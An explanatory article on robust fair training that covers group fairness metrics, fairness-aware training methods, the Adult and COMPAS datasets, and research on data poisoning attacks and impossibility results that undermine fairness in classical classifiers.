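# Robust fair training: keeping group fairness stable when data are perturbed

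## What does it mean for a classifier to be fair, and what can disturb that?

Robust fair training is the branch of machine learning that tries to build classifiers that treat demographic groups alike and keep doing so when the data change. A classifier is a rule, learned from past examples, that assigns each new case to a category. A binary classifier has two categories, such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Researchers judge its fairness by comparing how often it decides favorably, or wrongly, in each group. Several training methods can bring these rates close together on a particular dataset, but wrong labels, wrong records of group membership, slightly altered inputs or a different population can make them diverge again.

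### The fairness measures

The data describe each person by features X (income, employment, earlier debts), a label Y for what actually happened, and a sensitive attribute A, the recorded characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. Write Ŷ for the classifier's prediction, with 1 as the positive one. The common measures all rest on three rates, computed separately for each group a:

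- the positive prediction rate, PR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)
- the true positive rate, TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1)
- the false positive rate, FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0)

Demographic parity means that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, PR(0) = PR(1). The disparate impact ratio, min{PR(0)/PR(1), PR(1)/PR(0)}, compares the same rates and equals 1 at parity. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, TPR(0) = TPR(1), and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, FPR(0) = FPR(1). These last two definitions come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Real classifiers seldom reach exact equality, so researchers report a fairness gap, the absolute difference between the groups' rates, and accept a gap up to some tolerance ε. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*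 (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach in its definitions.

An invented bank with 200 loan applicants shows how the measures differ.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 12 | 6 |
| Approved in total | 60 | 36 |

The bank approves 60% of men and 36% of women, which gives a demographic parity gap of 0.24 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.36/0.60 = 0.60. Among those who would repay, it approves 48 of 60 men (0.80) and 30 of 40 women (0.75), so the equal opportunity gap is 0.05. Among those who would default, it approves 12 of 40 men (0.30) and 6 of 60 women (0.10), so the false positive rates differ by 0.20, which violates equalized odds. With a tolerance of 0.05, these decisions satisfy equal opportunity but fail the other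 criteria.

Researchers disagree about which measure to use. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified men and an equal share of unqualified women, and that the measure rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true outcomes differ. In the table, a bank that foresaw every default would approve 60 men and 40 women, for a ratio of only 0.67. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit the perfect predictor, but they depend on Y. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that both measures assume the labels are free of bias. This assumption becomes important once someone corrupts the labels.

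The disparate impact ratio derives from a US federal guideline on employee selection, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). Under the guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned this rule into a formula with a threshold of 0.8 in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). The formula is not equivalent to the legal concept. Feldman and colleagues note that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity, and the guideline makes allowance for samples too small to be reliable.

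### Ordinary ways to train for fairness

Reweighting changes the data before training begins. In the bank's records men repay more often than women, and a model fitted to those records will learn that association. Suppose the bank gives each woman who repaid a weight of 1.25 and each woman who defaulted a weight of 5/6. Each of these two groups of women then has a total weight of 50. Swapping the two weights for men gives the same totals, so the association disappears from the weighted data, which can then be used with an ordinary training algorithm. When the aim is equal opportunity, *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) balances only the weight on the two groups' positive examples. Other methods that adjust the data before training, which *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) surveys, change some labels or alter the features. A model trained on balanced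 data may still make unbalanced predictions.

Under a fairness constraint, the training algorithm minimizes the average loss while keeping the gap on the training data below ε. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) describe the usual way to solve this as a game over the quantity loss + λ × (gap − ε). One player adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, and the other raises the multiplier λ as long as the model violates the constraint. Fixing λ in advance turns the constraint into a penalty, and a larger λ then gives a smaller gap but lower accuracy. The gap is computed from yes-or-no decisions, so it changes in jumps that gradient methods cannot follow. The model is therefore trained with a smooth substitute for the gap.

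Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts the label, and the other, called the adversary, guesses the person's group from that prediction. This adversary is part of the training method and is unrelated to an attacker. In the bank's case, an adversary that guesses "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal guesses correctly for 60 men and 64 women, or 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training penalizes the classifier for the adversary's success until its predictions reveal as little as possible about the group. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the best adversary's score equals, up to a constant, the mutual information between prediction and group, which is zero exactly when demographic parity holds.

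Group-specific thresholds change a classifier's decisions without retraining it. Most classifiers compute a score and predict 1 when it exceeds a cut-off; Hardt and colleagues choose a separate cut-off for each group. For equal opportunity, they pick cut-offs that give the groups the same true positive rate. Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too, and there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that does both. The method then picks at random between two cut-offs within a group, and the result can be no better than the worst-served group allows. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites a result by Cruz and Hardt that no method acting before or during training achieves a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than thresholds applied to an already optimal classifier. In practice, however, the bank must know each applicant's sensitive attribute when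 it makes a decision, and often it does not.

### The datasets

Most experiments on these methods use a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles published between 2014 and mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 16 of CelebA. *FairSplit* (2026) still tests its method on all three.

Adult contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, usually with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. COMPAS is named after a commercial risk score used in US courts. Journalists at ProPublica assembled the data in 2016 from defendants in Broward County, Florida. Classifiers trained on it predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, so a positive prediction is unfavorable to the defendant. CelebA contains photographs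 of celebrities' faces with annotated attributes. Researchers predict one attribute and compare groups defined by another, such as sex.

The Adult dataset's weakness is its income threshold of $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to their source and found that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model can therefore score well on those groups by predicting that everyone earns less than $50,000. A plain logistic regression reached 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women. When they moved the threshold towards $25,000, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more, so a method that loses little accuracy on Adult may do so only because of the cut-off. Their replacement, ACSIncome, has 1.66 million records from 2018 and lets users choose the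 cut-off.

The COMPAS data have problems in both the selection of defendants and the labels. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not observe for two years but kept reoffenders regardless of date. As a result, the standard file contains 998 too many reoffenders, and its two-year reoffending rate is 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the error changes the risk score's predictive values but hardly affects its false positive and false negative rates. Bao and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), arguing that the labels do not validly measure reoffending and that there is no reliable ground truth against which to correct them.

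Comparisons between papers also need some care. *FairSplit* divides COMPAS defendants into four groups by sex and age, the smallest of which makes up 5% of the data, while *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* compares two racial groups among the 5,278 defendants left after filtering. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that such preprocessing choices often go undocumented, even though they affect the results.

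### Where a perturbation can enter

A perturbation can enter through the training data if labels or features are wrong or, as in ProPublica's file, the selection of people is skewed. Clerical errors, careless crowd workers and old prejudices in the records all produce such faults without an adversary. When an adversary produces them, it is called data poisoning; *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents an attack that degrades fairness while maintaining overall performance. Theorists often work with a model called malicious noise, which Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) applied to fairness in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*. Each training example is marked at random with probability α, the corruption rate, and an adversary who knows everything about the data and the learning algorithm may replace the marked examples with anything. Theorists assume so strong an adversary because a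 method that withstands it also withstands any accident of the same extent.

The record of group membership can be wrong even when the features and labels are right. This can happen without an adversary, as when people decline to state their race or an analyst guesses it from a surname. Sometimes the noise is intentional and benign. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* considers data collectors who randomize the sensitive attribute to protect privacy. When group membership is wrong, the training method equalizes rates between the wrong sets of people. Group-specific thresholds are affected by these errors twice, because they use the attribute in training and again at every decision. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) studies this case.

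Inputs can be disturbed at prediction time, after training is over. A prediction can flip when an applicant adjusts a reported figure or someone changes a few pixels in a photograph. If predictions are easier to flip in one group than in the other, the gap between the groups widens even though the model is the same. Typing errors and poor cameras also disturb inputs, but the standard analysis assumes an adversary, real or imagined, who makes the most harmful change within a fixed limit.

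Finally, the population a classifier is used on may differ from the one behind the training data. This is called distribution shift, and it can occur without an adversary or any errors in the records. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of a disease model that is fair in one hospital but unfair in another that serves a different community. The shift may be in the mix of groups, the features, how common the positive label is, or how features and labels relate.

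*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes group fairness as a kind of stability under one such change, a shift in the mix of groups. In the bank's table, if women are a share π of the applicants, the overall approval rate is 0.60 − 0.24π. The size of the slope, 0.24, is the demographic parity gap, so parity holds exactly when the overall rate does not change with the mix of groups.

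### Three meanings of a small gap

A claim that the gap is small can refer to the training data, clean test data, or the worst case over a set of distributions. Let Δ(h; D) be the gap of a classifier h on data or distribution D. A fairness constraint controls Δ(h; S), where S is the training sample. The gap that affects the people the classifier will judge is Δ(h; P), where P is the true distribution, and clean test data give an estimate of it. A robust guarantee concerns the maximum of Δ(h; Q) over every distribution Q in an uncertainty set U. Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one of these gaps as evidence about another.

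Fairness on S may not carry over to P even when nobody has tampered with the data. Cotter and colleagues trained small neural networks, deliberately larger than the task required, under fairness constraints and averaged the results over 100 runs. On Adult, the networks met the constraint in training but missed it by 0.011 on test data. On COMPAS, they met it with a margin of 0.005 in training but missed it by 0.038 on test data, only slightly better than networks trained without any constraint, which missed it by 0.046. When they instead fitted the model on one half of the training data and set the multiplier λ on the other half, the test violations fell to 0.005 on Adult and 0.004 on COMPAS, but the error rate rose from 15.6% to 16.9% and from 35.3% to 37.8%, respectively.

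Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, where they compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties on COMPAS. All four showed a larger gap on test data than in training, most clearly when data were scarce, and some penalties doubled the difference. Their bound on this difference contains the factor 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For 200 people split evenly the factor is about 0.020, and for a split of 190 to 10 it is 0.089. The smaller group contributes most of the second value, which is intuitive, since with only 40 repaying women in the bank's table, one changed decision moves their true positive rate by 2.5 points. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that a measured parity gap carries over to the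 population if the model has not adapted too closely to the sample and neither group is very small.

A single test result can also be due to chance. On COMPAS, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individually trained models had very different error rates by group, and that averaging many models removed most of the unfairness. If a new method beats an old one on only a handful of random seeds, that is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

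The data used to measure fairness must also be clean. If an attacker has poisoned a dataset, a held-out part of it is poisoned too, and a small gap there is little evidence of a small gap on P. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore train on corrupted data but measure both accuracy and fairness on the uncorrupted distribution. Experiments that inject errors into COMPAS cannot fully do this, because the "clean" version they test on has the faults described above.

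Even a trustworthy estimate of Δ(h; P) applies only to the population P. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) therefore required the gap to stay small under every reweighting of the training data within a given set, which lowered test accuracy somewhat. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead uses a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution that can be reached from the sample by moving its probability mass a limited distance. One of its experiments, on home-equity credit applications, repeated three steps 10,000 times: draw 1,000 records, train a classifier, and compute all three gaps. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the true one, as a safe upper estimate should.

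The guarantee that a worst-case gap provides depends on which perturbations the set includes. Suppose the bank keeps approving 75% of the women who would repay and 10% of those who would default, the men's figures stay fixed, and the set allows the share of women who would repay to range from 30% to 50%. The women's approval rate then ranges from 29.5% to 42.5%, and the worst-case demographic parity gap is 0.305, compared with 0.24 in the original table. In a town where only 20% of the women would repay, the gap is 0.37, which exceeds the worst case because 20% is outside the set.

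## How do corrupted training data make a model unfair?

Roh and colleagues motivate FR-Train, their defense against corrupted data, with an invented example in which two wrong labels harm a fair classifier more than an ordinary one. Five men and five women apply for a loan. A single feature ranks them from left to right, and the six on the right, four men and two women, would repay. The classifier approves everyone to the right of a cut-off. When fairness is ignored, the best cut-off approves exactly those six, for an accuracy of 1.0. But it approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. A fair classifier, which must approve both groups at the same rate, reaches an accuracy of 0.8.

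Suppose someone now flips the labels of two creditworthy men, the fifth and seventh applicants from the left, to mark them as defaulters. Both classifiers learn from the altered labels, but Roh and colleagues score them against the true ones. The unconstrained classifier's accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and its ratio rises to 0.67 because the one person it now wrongly refuses is a man. The fair classifier's accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while its ratio stays at 1. The unconstrained classifier can move its cut-off by a single applicant, but the fair one can only use cut-offs that approve as many women as men. Trained on the false labels, it ends up with a cut-off that approves only two people and refuses four who would repay.

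The effect also appeared in a larger simulation, in which Roh and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a synthetic training set, all within one group. A standard fairness constraint then gave lower accuracy for the same level of fairness. They explain that the false labels look like additional bias, which the training method is designed to correct.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who poisons data does not choose the model. The attacker chooses records, a learning algorithm fits a model to them, and the damage shows only when that model meets clean data. Let C be the clean training records, B the poisoned ones and S = C ∪ B the sample that the learner receives. The problem then has two levels:

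- The learner picks ĥ, the classifier with the lowest average loss on S. If it uses a fairness constraint, it considers only classifiers with Δ(h; S) ≤ ε.
- The attacker picks B so as to maximize J(ĥ; P), a measure of harm on the true distribution P.

J can be the error rate, the fairness gap or a weighted sum of the two. Any constraint applies to S but not to P, which the attacker can exploit.

Attack papers usually state the attacker's budget as the ratio of poisoned to clean records. If this ratio is ρ, the corruption rate is α = ρ/(1 + ρ), so ρ = 0.1 means that 9.1% of the final training set is poisoned, and ρ = 1 means that half of it is. The adversary in the malicious noise model can corrupt only a random subset of the records, but this attacker does not have that limit.

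Nobody can solve this problem exactly for realistic datasets, because each candidate B requires training a new model and there are too many candidates to try. The attacks below are approximations, so an ideal attacker could do at least as much damage. These attacks worsen a model's decisions in general, unlike hidden triggers, which change its behavior only when an input contains a chosen cue.

### What the attackers aim for

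Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, set out to lower the disparate impact ratio of an ordinary classifier without much loss of accuracy, since a large loss would reveal the attack. They replace the ratio with a smoother score, computed as if everyone in the disadvantaged group deserved a favorable decision and everyone in the other group an unfavorable one. The attacker then looks for training points that make the classifier do as badly as possible on this score. On 2,000 synthetic records and on 6,167 COMPAS defendants, the gaps between groups grew while accuracy fell more modestly. The effect on the synthetic data was larger where the groups already differed more. An older attack designed only to cause errors changed fairness on COMPAS far less.

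*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposed two other attacks. The influence attack maximizes a weighted sum of the classification error and the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the decision boundary. A higher weight on the covariance shifts the harm from accuracy to fairness. The anchoring attack puts mislabeled records close to real members of the same group, so that the model misclassifies people who resemble them. It usually reduces accuracy less than the influence attack does.

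Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on COMPAS, the German Credit dataset of credit-risk records, and a survey of drug use. They used sex as the sensitive attribute and added up to one poisoned record for each clean one. The influence attack widened the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps most, and the anchoring attack did more harm than an attack using Solans and colleagues' objective in most cases. An attack aimed only at accuracy again had little effect on fairness.

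Many poisoning attacks use gradients to calculate how a small change in a training record would change the fitted model. Decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers change in jumps, so they don't provide these gradients. Solans and colleagues designed poisoned records using a logistic regression, then tested the same records on other models. The records clearly harmed support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers but affected decision trees and random forests less.

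The November 2025 attack in *Adversarial Bias* needs no gradients. It pushes the model towards predicting group membership itself, so that everyone in one group receives the positive prediction and no one in the other does. Such a model has demographic parity and equalized odds gaps of 1, the largest possible value. The paper proves that enough poisoned data will always produce this outcome in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent once the label is known. For other models, the evidence is only experimental.

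Those experiments tested four types of model on German Credit, COMPAS and the drug data. With as many poisoned records as clean ones, the equalized odds gap rose by between 0.16 and 0.83, and the gap itself reached 1 in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. On decision trees the gap rose by 0.73 to 0.78, whereas the variant of Mehrabi and colleagues' random anchoring attack selected for unfairness changed it by between −0.04 and +0.21.

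Accuracy also fell by 4 to 42 points, and by more than 20 in ten of the twelve combinations. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the anchoring attack added 0.67 to the gap and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the new attack added 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28. At this budget, anyone who checks accuracy on clean data would notice the attack that *Adversarial Bias* describes as stealthy.

None of the models in these three papers had a fairness constraint. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) attacked models that did, and let the attacker choose how much to target accuracy and how much to target fairness. On COMPAS, a support vector machine trained for equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.12 had an accuracy of 95.0% and a fairness gap of 0.108 on the test data. The researchers then added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. An attack aimed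 only at fairness lowered accuracy to 85.3% and raised the gap to 0.126. An attack aimed only at accuracy lowered accuracy to 81.1% but also reduced the gap to 0.083, so poisoning can make a model slightly fairer while making it much less accurate. The most efficient attack on fairness altered one yes-or-no feature in each candidate record, which raised the gap to 0.195 and lowered accuracy by only four points.

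### Why a fairness constraint can make the damage worse

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, compared models with and without fairness constraints under attacks of the same size. In one attack, adversarial sampling, the attacker chooses which genuine records to add but cannot change their features or labels. In the other, adversarial labeling, the attacker can also flip the labels of the added records. Both attacks aim to raise the error rate on clean test data, so any harm to fairness is a side effect.

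The models were logistic regressions trained for equalized odds, with race as the sensitive attribute on COMPAS and sex on Adult. One method imposes a fairness constraint with a chosen tolerance during training. The other, from Hardt and colleagues, corrects the decisions after training so that the groups' error rates match exactly on the training data. The results below are for COMPAS with one poisoned record per ten clean ones, averaged over 100 runs. The gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates between the groups, measured on clean test data.

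| Training method | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: sampling attack | Accuracy: labeling attack | Gap: clean | Gap: sampling attack | Gap: labeling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Tolerance 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 77.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Tolerance 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Exact correction after training | 87.4% | 71.6% | 70.1% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

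Adding genuine records lowered the unconstrained model's accuracy by 6 points and that of the model with a tolerance of 0.01 by more than 20. The constrained model also became less fair than the unconstrained one, with a gap of 0.37 compared with 0.26. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 within the same method increased both the accuracy loss and the unfairness. Flipping labels as well lowered the constrained models' accuracy by only another two or three points.

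Chang and colleagues also tried an attack that ignores fairness and selects records only for their high loss. It raised the gap of the model with a tolerance of 0.01 from 0.06 to 0.30. The finding that attacks on accuracy have little effect on the fairness of unconstrained models therefore does not hold for constrained ones.

The most effective attack put most of its records in the smallest group with the rarest label. In the clean COMPAS training data, about 152 of 2,111 people belonged to the smaller racial group and had the positive label. The attacker added 211 records, enough to outnumber them. Equalized odds gives the error rate among these few people as much weight as the rate among the roughly 670 people in the larger group with the same label.

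An unconstrained model can ignore the poisoned records. It misclassified nearly all of them and remained fairly accurate on everyone else. The fairness constraint requires the two groups to have similar error rates, so the learner must either fit the poisoned records or misclassify more people in the larger group. Chang and colleagues observed both effects. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model classified about 20% of the poisoned records correctly, and almost 40% when the attacker doubled the budget. The larger group also lost more accuracy than the smaller one, whereas the smaller group lost more without the constraint.

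On Adult, the sampling attack did less harm. It lowered the accuracy of the model with a tolerance of 0.01 from 93.8% to about 92%, although it raised the gap of the exactly corrected model from 0.03 to 0.19. The labeling attack lowered the accuracy of the 0.01 model to 80.9%, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

On Adult, an attacker also does not need to choose the records carefully. Chang and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen records and added them to the training data. This raised the gap of the 0.01 model from 0.04 to 0.24, but that of the unconstrained model only from 0.07 to 0.08. This may be because the clean training set contained only about 400 high-earning women among 15,385 people. About 420 of the roughly 1,540 flipped records would be low-earning women relabeled as high earners, which more than doubles the number of women with that label.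 On COMPAS, where the smallest group is not as small, random flips barely changed the gap.

These effects might be smaller on the full, noisier dataset. Before the experiments, Chang and colleagues removed the records that a model predicted worst, 40% of COMPAS and 10% of Adult, from the clean training and test data. This raised logistic regression's accuracy on COMPAS from 67% to 94%. They left the removed records in the attacker's pool, where they made up 2,112 of 2,639 COMPAS records. The sampling attacker could therefore add real but unusual records of a kind that the clean data lacked. Careful selection also mattered, because random picks from these unusual records lowered the accuracy of the 0.01 model only to 88.2%.

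Van and colleagues prepared COMPAS in the same way and found that the effect of a tighter constraint depends on the fairness measure. The table shows the results of their sampling attack when it targets only fairness, again with one poisoned record per ten clean ones.

| Constraint | Tolerance | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: attacked | Gap: clean | Gap: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.12 | 95.0% | 85.3% | 0.108 | 0.126 |
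| Equalized odds | 0.05 | 94.8% | 80.2% | 0.082 | 0.185 |
| Demographic parity | 0.12 | 88.7% | 85.3% | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| Demographic parity | 0.05 | 76.8% | 75.0% | 0.095 | 0.099 |

Under equalized odds, the stricter tolerance made the attacked model less fair. Under demographic parity, it made the model fairer with or without the attack, although accuracy was low from the start. A likely reason is that demographic parity compares whole groups. The smaller racial group makes up about 40% of these data, but its members with the positive label make up only 7%, so the same number of poisoned records has less influence on demographic parity. These figures are averages over five runs, and in Chang and colleagues' experiments the gap typically varied by 0.04 to 0.09 between runs, so a change from 0.108 to 0.126 could easily be chance, while a change from 0.082 to 0.185 is less likely to be.

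The two papers report different strengths for the earlier attack. Van and colleagues measured gaps of only 0.05 to 0.16 when they ran the sampling attack of Chang and colleagues. However, they describe the weaker of the two algorithms in the earlier paper. Chang and colleagues reported gaps of 0.12 to 0.25 for that algorithm on COMPAS. Van and colleagues also attacked a support vector machine instead of a logistic regression.

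### The leverage of small groups

Simple arithmetic shows why a small group is such a good target. Suppose a group has a share r of the clean data, and an attacker who controls a fraction α of the final training set puts every poisoned record into that group. The group then consists of (1 − α)r clean records and α poisoned ones, as fractions of the whole dataset. The poisoned share of the group is

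w = α / ((1 − α)r + α).

If the clean members have a positive rate p and all the poisoned members are positive, the group's measured rate rises by w(1 − p). If all the poisoned members are negative, it falls by wp. The change cannot exceed w in either case. At α = 0.05, this limit is about 9.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half the data and 34.5 points for one that makes up a tenth.

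In the bank's records from the previous section, women are half of the applicants and 40% of them repay. An attacker who controls 5% of the data could raise their recorded repayment rate by up to 5.7 percentage points or lower it by up to 3.8. If women were a tenth of the applicants, an attacker with the same share of the data could raise the rate by up to 20.7 points or lower it by up to 13.8.

The limit also applies to the predictions of any fixed classifier. Suppose a classifier meets a demographic parity constraint with a tolerance of 0.05 on poisoned data, and all the poison is in a group that makes up a tenth of the clean records. Its gap on the clean records could be as large as 0.05 + 0.345 = 0.395. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, r is the share of people who are in the group and have the relevant label, which is smaller still. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues,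 where α was 9.1%, w could reach 58% on COMPAS (r = 0.072) and 79% on Adult (r = 0.026), provided the attacker had enough suitable records.

This calculation bounds how misleading the measured rates can be, but it does not show which model a learner will choose in response. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that no learner can avoid all of the damage.

Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, calculated how little corruption is enough to cancel a constraint entirely. Their attacker can change recorded labels and group memberships but not features. The learner looks for the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity exactly, and the attacker wants it to return the model it would have chosen without the constraint. Let m₀ and m₁ be the shares of the whole population that have the positive label and belong to group 0 or group 1.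 If the best unconstrained model is unique, the smallest fraction of the data that the attacker must change is

(equal opportunity gap) × m₀m₁/(m₀ + m₁) ÷ max{TPR, FNR},

where TPR is the model's true positive rate for both groups together and FNR = 1 − TPR. The less unfair the unconstrained model is, the less corruption it takes to make it look fair. When one group has very few positive examples, the required fraction is roughly proportional to their share, so it shrinks towards zero with them.

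Suppose the bank's decisions came from such an unconstrained model. The gap is 0.05, men who would repay make up 30% of all applicants and women who would repay make up 20%, and the bank approves 78% of those who would repay. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.12 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.8% of the data, which is fewer than two of the 200 applicants. The attacker doesn't need to change any labels. If two of the ten creditworthy women whom the bank refused were recorded as men, the apparent true positive rates would become 48/62 (77.4%) for men and 30/38 (78.9%) for women, reducing the gap from 5 points to 1.5.

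The exact formula covers only this one target. For any other target model, Jo and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the necessary corruption, which can be far apart. Their theorem also assumes a learner with unlimited computing power and complete information about the corrupted distribution. Canceling the constraint leaves the model as unfair as it would have been without one, whereas the attacks of Chang and colleagues made models even less fair than that.

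### How realistic are these attackers?

Most of this work assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the clean training data and knows the type of model, its training settings and the fairness constraint. Van and colleagues assume much the same, and Jo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole learning procedure. These assumptions are sensible for finding the worst case, but few outsiders would know so much about a bank's training process.

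Solans and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who has access to neither the model nor its training data. The attacker collects other data from the same population, uses a substitute model to create the poisoned records, and never queries the real model. The attack still increased unfairness on COMPAS. Once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, however, the attack's effects became erratic and accuracy fell so sharply that the model's owner could easily notice. *Adversarial Bias* also uses a substitute model, but its attacker has access to the original training data. The paper leaves poorly matched substitutes to future work.

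An attacker may find it easier to get access to the data than to learn about the model. Chang and colleagues concede that inventing loan applications is difficult. They have in mind an insider who influences which records enter the training set, or whose own decisions later serve as labels. Solans and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be the developer of a tool that predicts reoffending, or a hostile minority of participants in an online survey. Mehrabi and colleagues mention people who want to discredit a government agency's model by making it look unfair, and people who would profit from biased credit decisions.

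In the COMPAS experiments, a corruption rate of 9% took only 211 records, though that rate would be hard to reach in a dataset with millions of records. The attack also takes little computing time. Van and colleagues generated their poisoned records at this budget in 9 to 17 seconds, while three older attacks took between 19 and 92 minutes.

Checking individual records offers little protection against adversarial sampling, because every added record is genuine. Mehrabi and colleagues also restrict their poisoned points to ones that an anomaly detector would accept. Counting records by group and label is more promising. In the COMPAS experiment, the smallest group-and-label category could grow from about 152 people to more than 360, which would stand out to anyone who knew roughly how many to expect. Without reliable population figures, the change could pass for an ordinary feature of the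 data.

All of these results come from simulations on public or synthetic datasets with fairly simple models, and none of the papers reports an attack on a system in use. The same damage can occur without an attacker, though. Solans and colleagues give the example of annotators who systematically mislabel images of people with a certain skin color, and the random label flips on Adult required no knowledge of the model.

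## How much protection from corrupted data is possible in principle?

The attacks in the previous section defeated particular training methods, and a better method might have resisted them. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, for demographic parity and equal opportunity, every training method fails on some problems when the data are corrupted. More data cannot reduce the margin of failure, which grows as the smaller group shrinks.

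Konstantinov and Lampert use the malicious noise model described in the first section. Each of n training examples is marked at random with probability α, here below one half, and an all-knowing adversary may replace the marked examples. They judge the learner's classifier by its error rate and its fairness gap, both measured on the true distribution P.

The learner works with a fixed class H of classifiers, such as all cut-offs on a credit score. A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return something outside H, such as a random mixture of two members. The learner has unlimited computing time, so the negative results hold however slow the algorithm is.

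Their first theorem concerns demographic parity. Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ = 1 − P₀. There is a finite class H such that, for every proper learner, some distribution, some adversary and some classifier h* in H together have the following effect. With probability at least one half, the learner's classifier is worse than h* on both counts:

- its error rate is higher by at least min{α/(1−α), 2P₀P₁}
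- its demographic parity gap is larger by at least min{α/(2P₀P₁(1−α)), 1}

Neither bound depends on the sample size n. The first is close to an older result by Kearns and Li, who showed that malicious noise reduces accuracy by about this much even without a fairness requirement. The second is new. The theorem guarantees that each learner has some hard problem, which may be tailored to that learner, so it does not mean that every dataset is this vulnerable.

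### Two worlds that produce the same data

The proof constructs two worlds that require different classifiers but whose data the adversary can make identical. In an invented example, 10% of a bank's applicants are women, α = 0.01, and η = α/(1−α) ≈ 0.0101. Every applicant has one of four profiles, and the bank sees only the profile when it decides. In both worlds, profile 1 consists of men who repay and profile 2 of women who default. Profiles 3 and 4 each make up η/2 of the applicants, or about 0.5%. In world 0, profile 3 consists of women who repay and profile 4 of men who default. In world 1, these two groups swap profiles.

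The class H contains only two classifiers, h₀ and h₁. Both approve profile 1 and refuse profile 2, but only h₀ approves profile 3 and only h₁ approves profile 4. In world 0, h₀ makes no mistakes. It approves 5.1% of women and 99.4% of men, a gap of 0.944. In the same world, h₁ refuses the women who would repay and approves the men who would default. It is wrong about 1.01% of applicants, and its gap is 1 because it approves every man and no woman. Choosing h₁ in world 0 therefore raises the error rate by η and the parity gap by η/(2P₀P₁) = 0.056. Choosing h₀ in world 1 raises both by the same amounts.

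The adversary has to hide which world the bank is in. In world 0, the adversary replaces half of the marked records with men of profile 3 who defaulted and half with women of profile 4 who repaid. These are the people who would be genuine in world 1. In world 1, the adversary plants the people who would be genuine in world 0. Out of every 10,000 records, the bank then receives on average:

| Profile | Sex | Recorded outcome | Records | World 0 | World 1 |
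|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Repaid | 8,860 | Genuine | Genuine |
| 2 | Woman | Defaulted | 940 | Genuine | Genuine |
| 3 | Woman | Repaid | 50 | Genuine | Planted |
| 3 | Man | Defaulted | 50 | Planted | Genuine |
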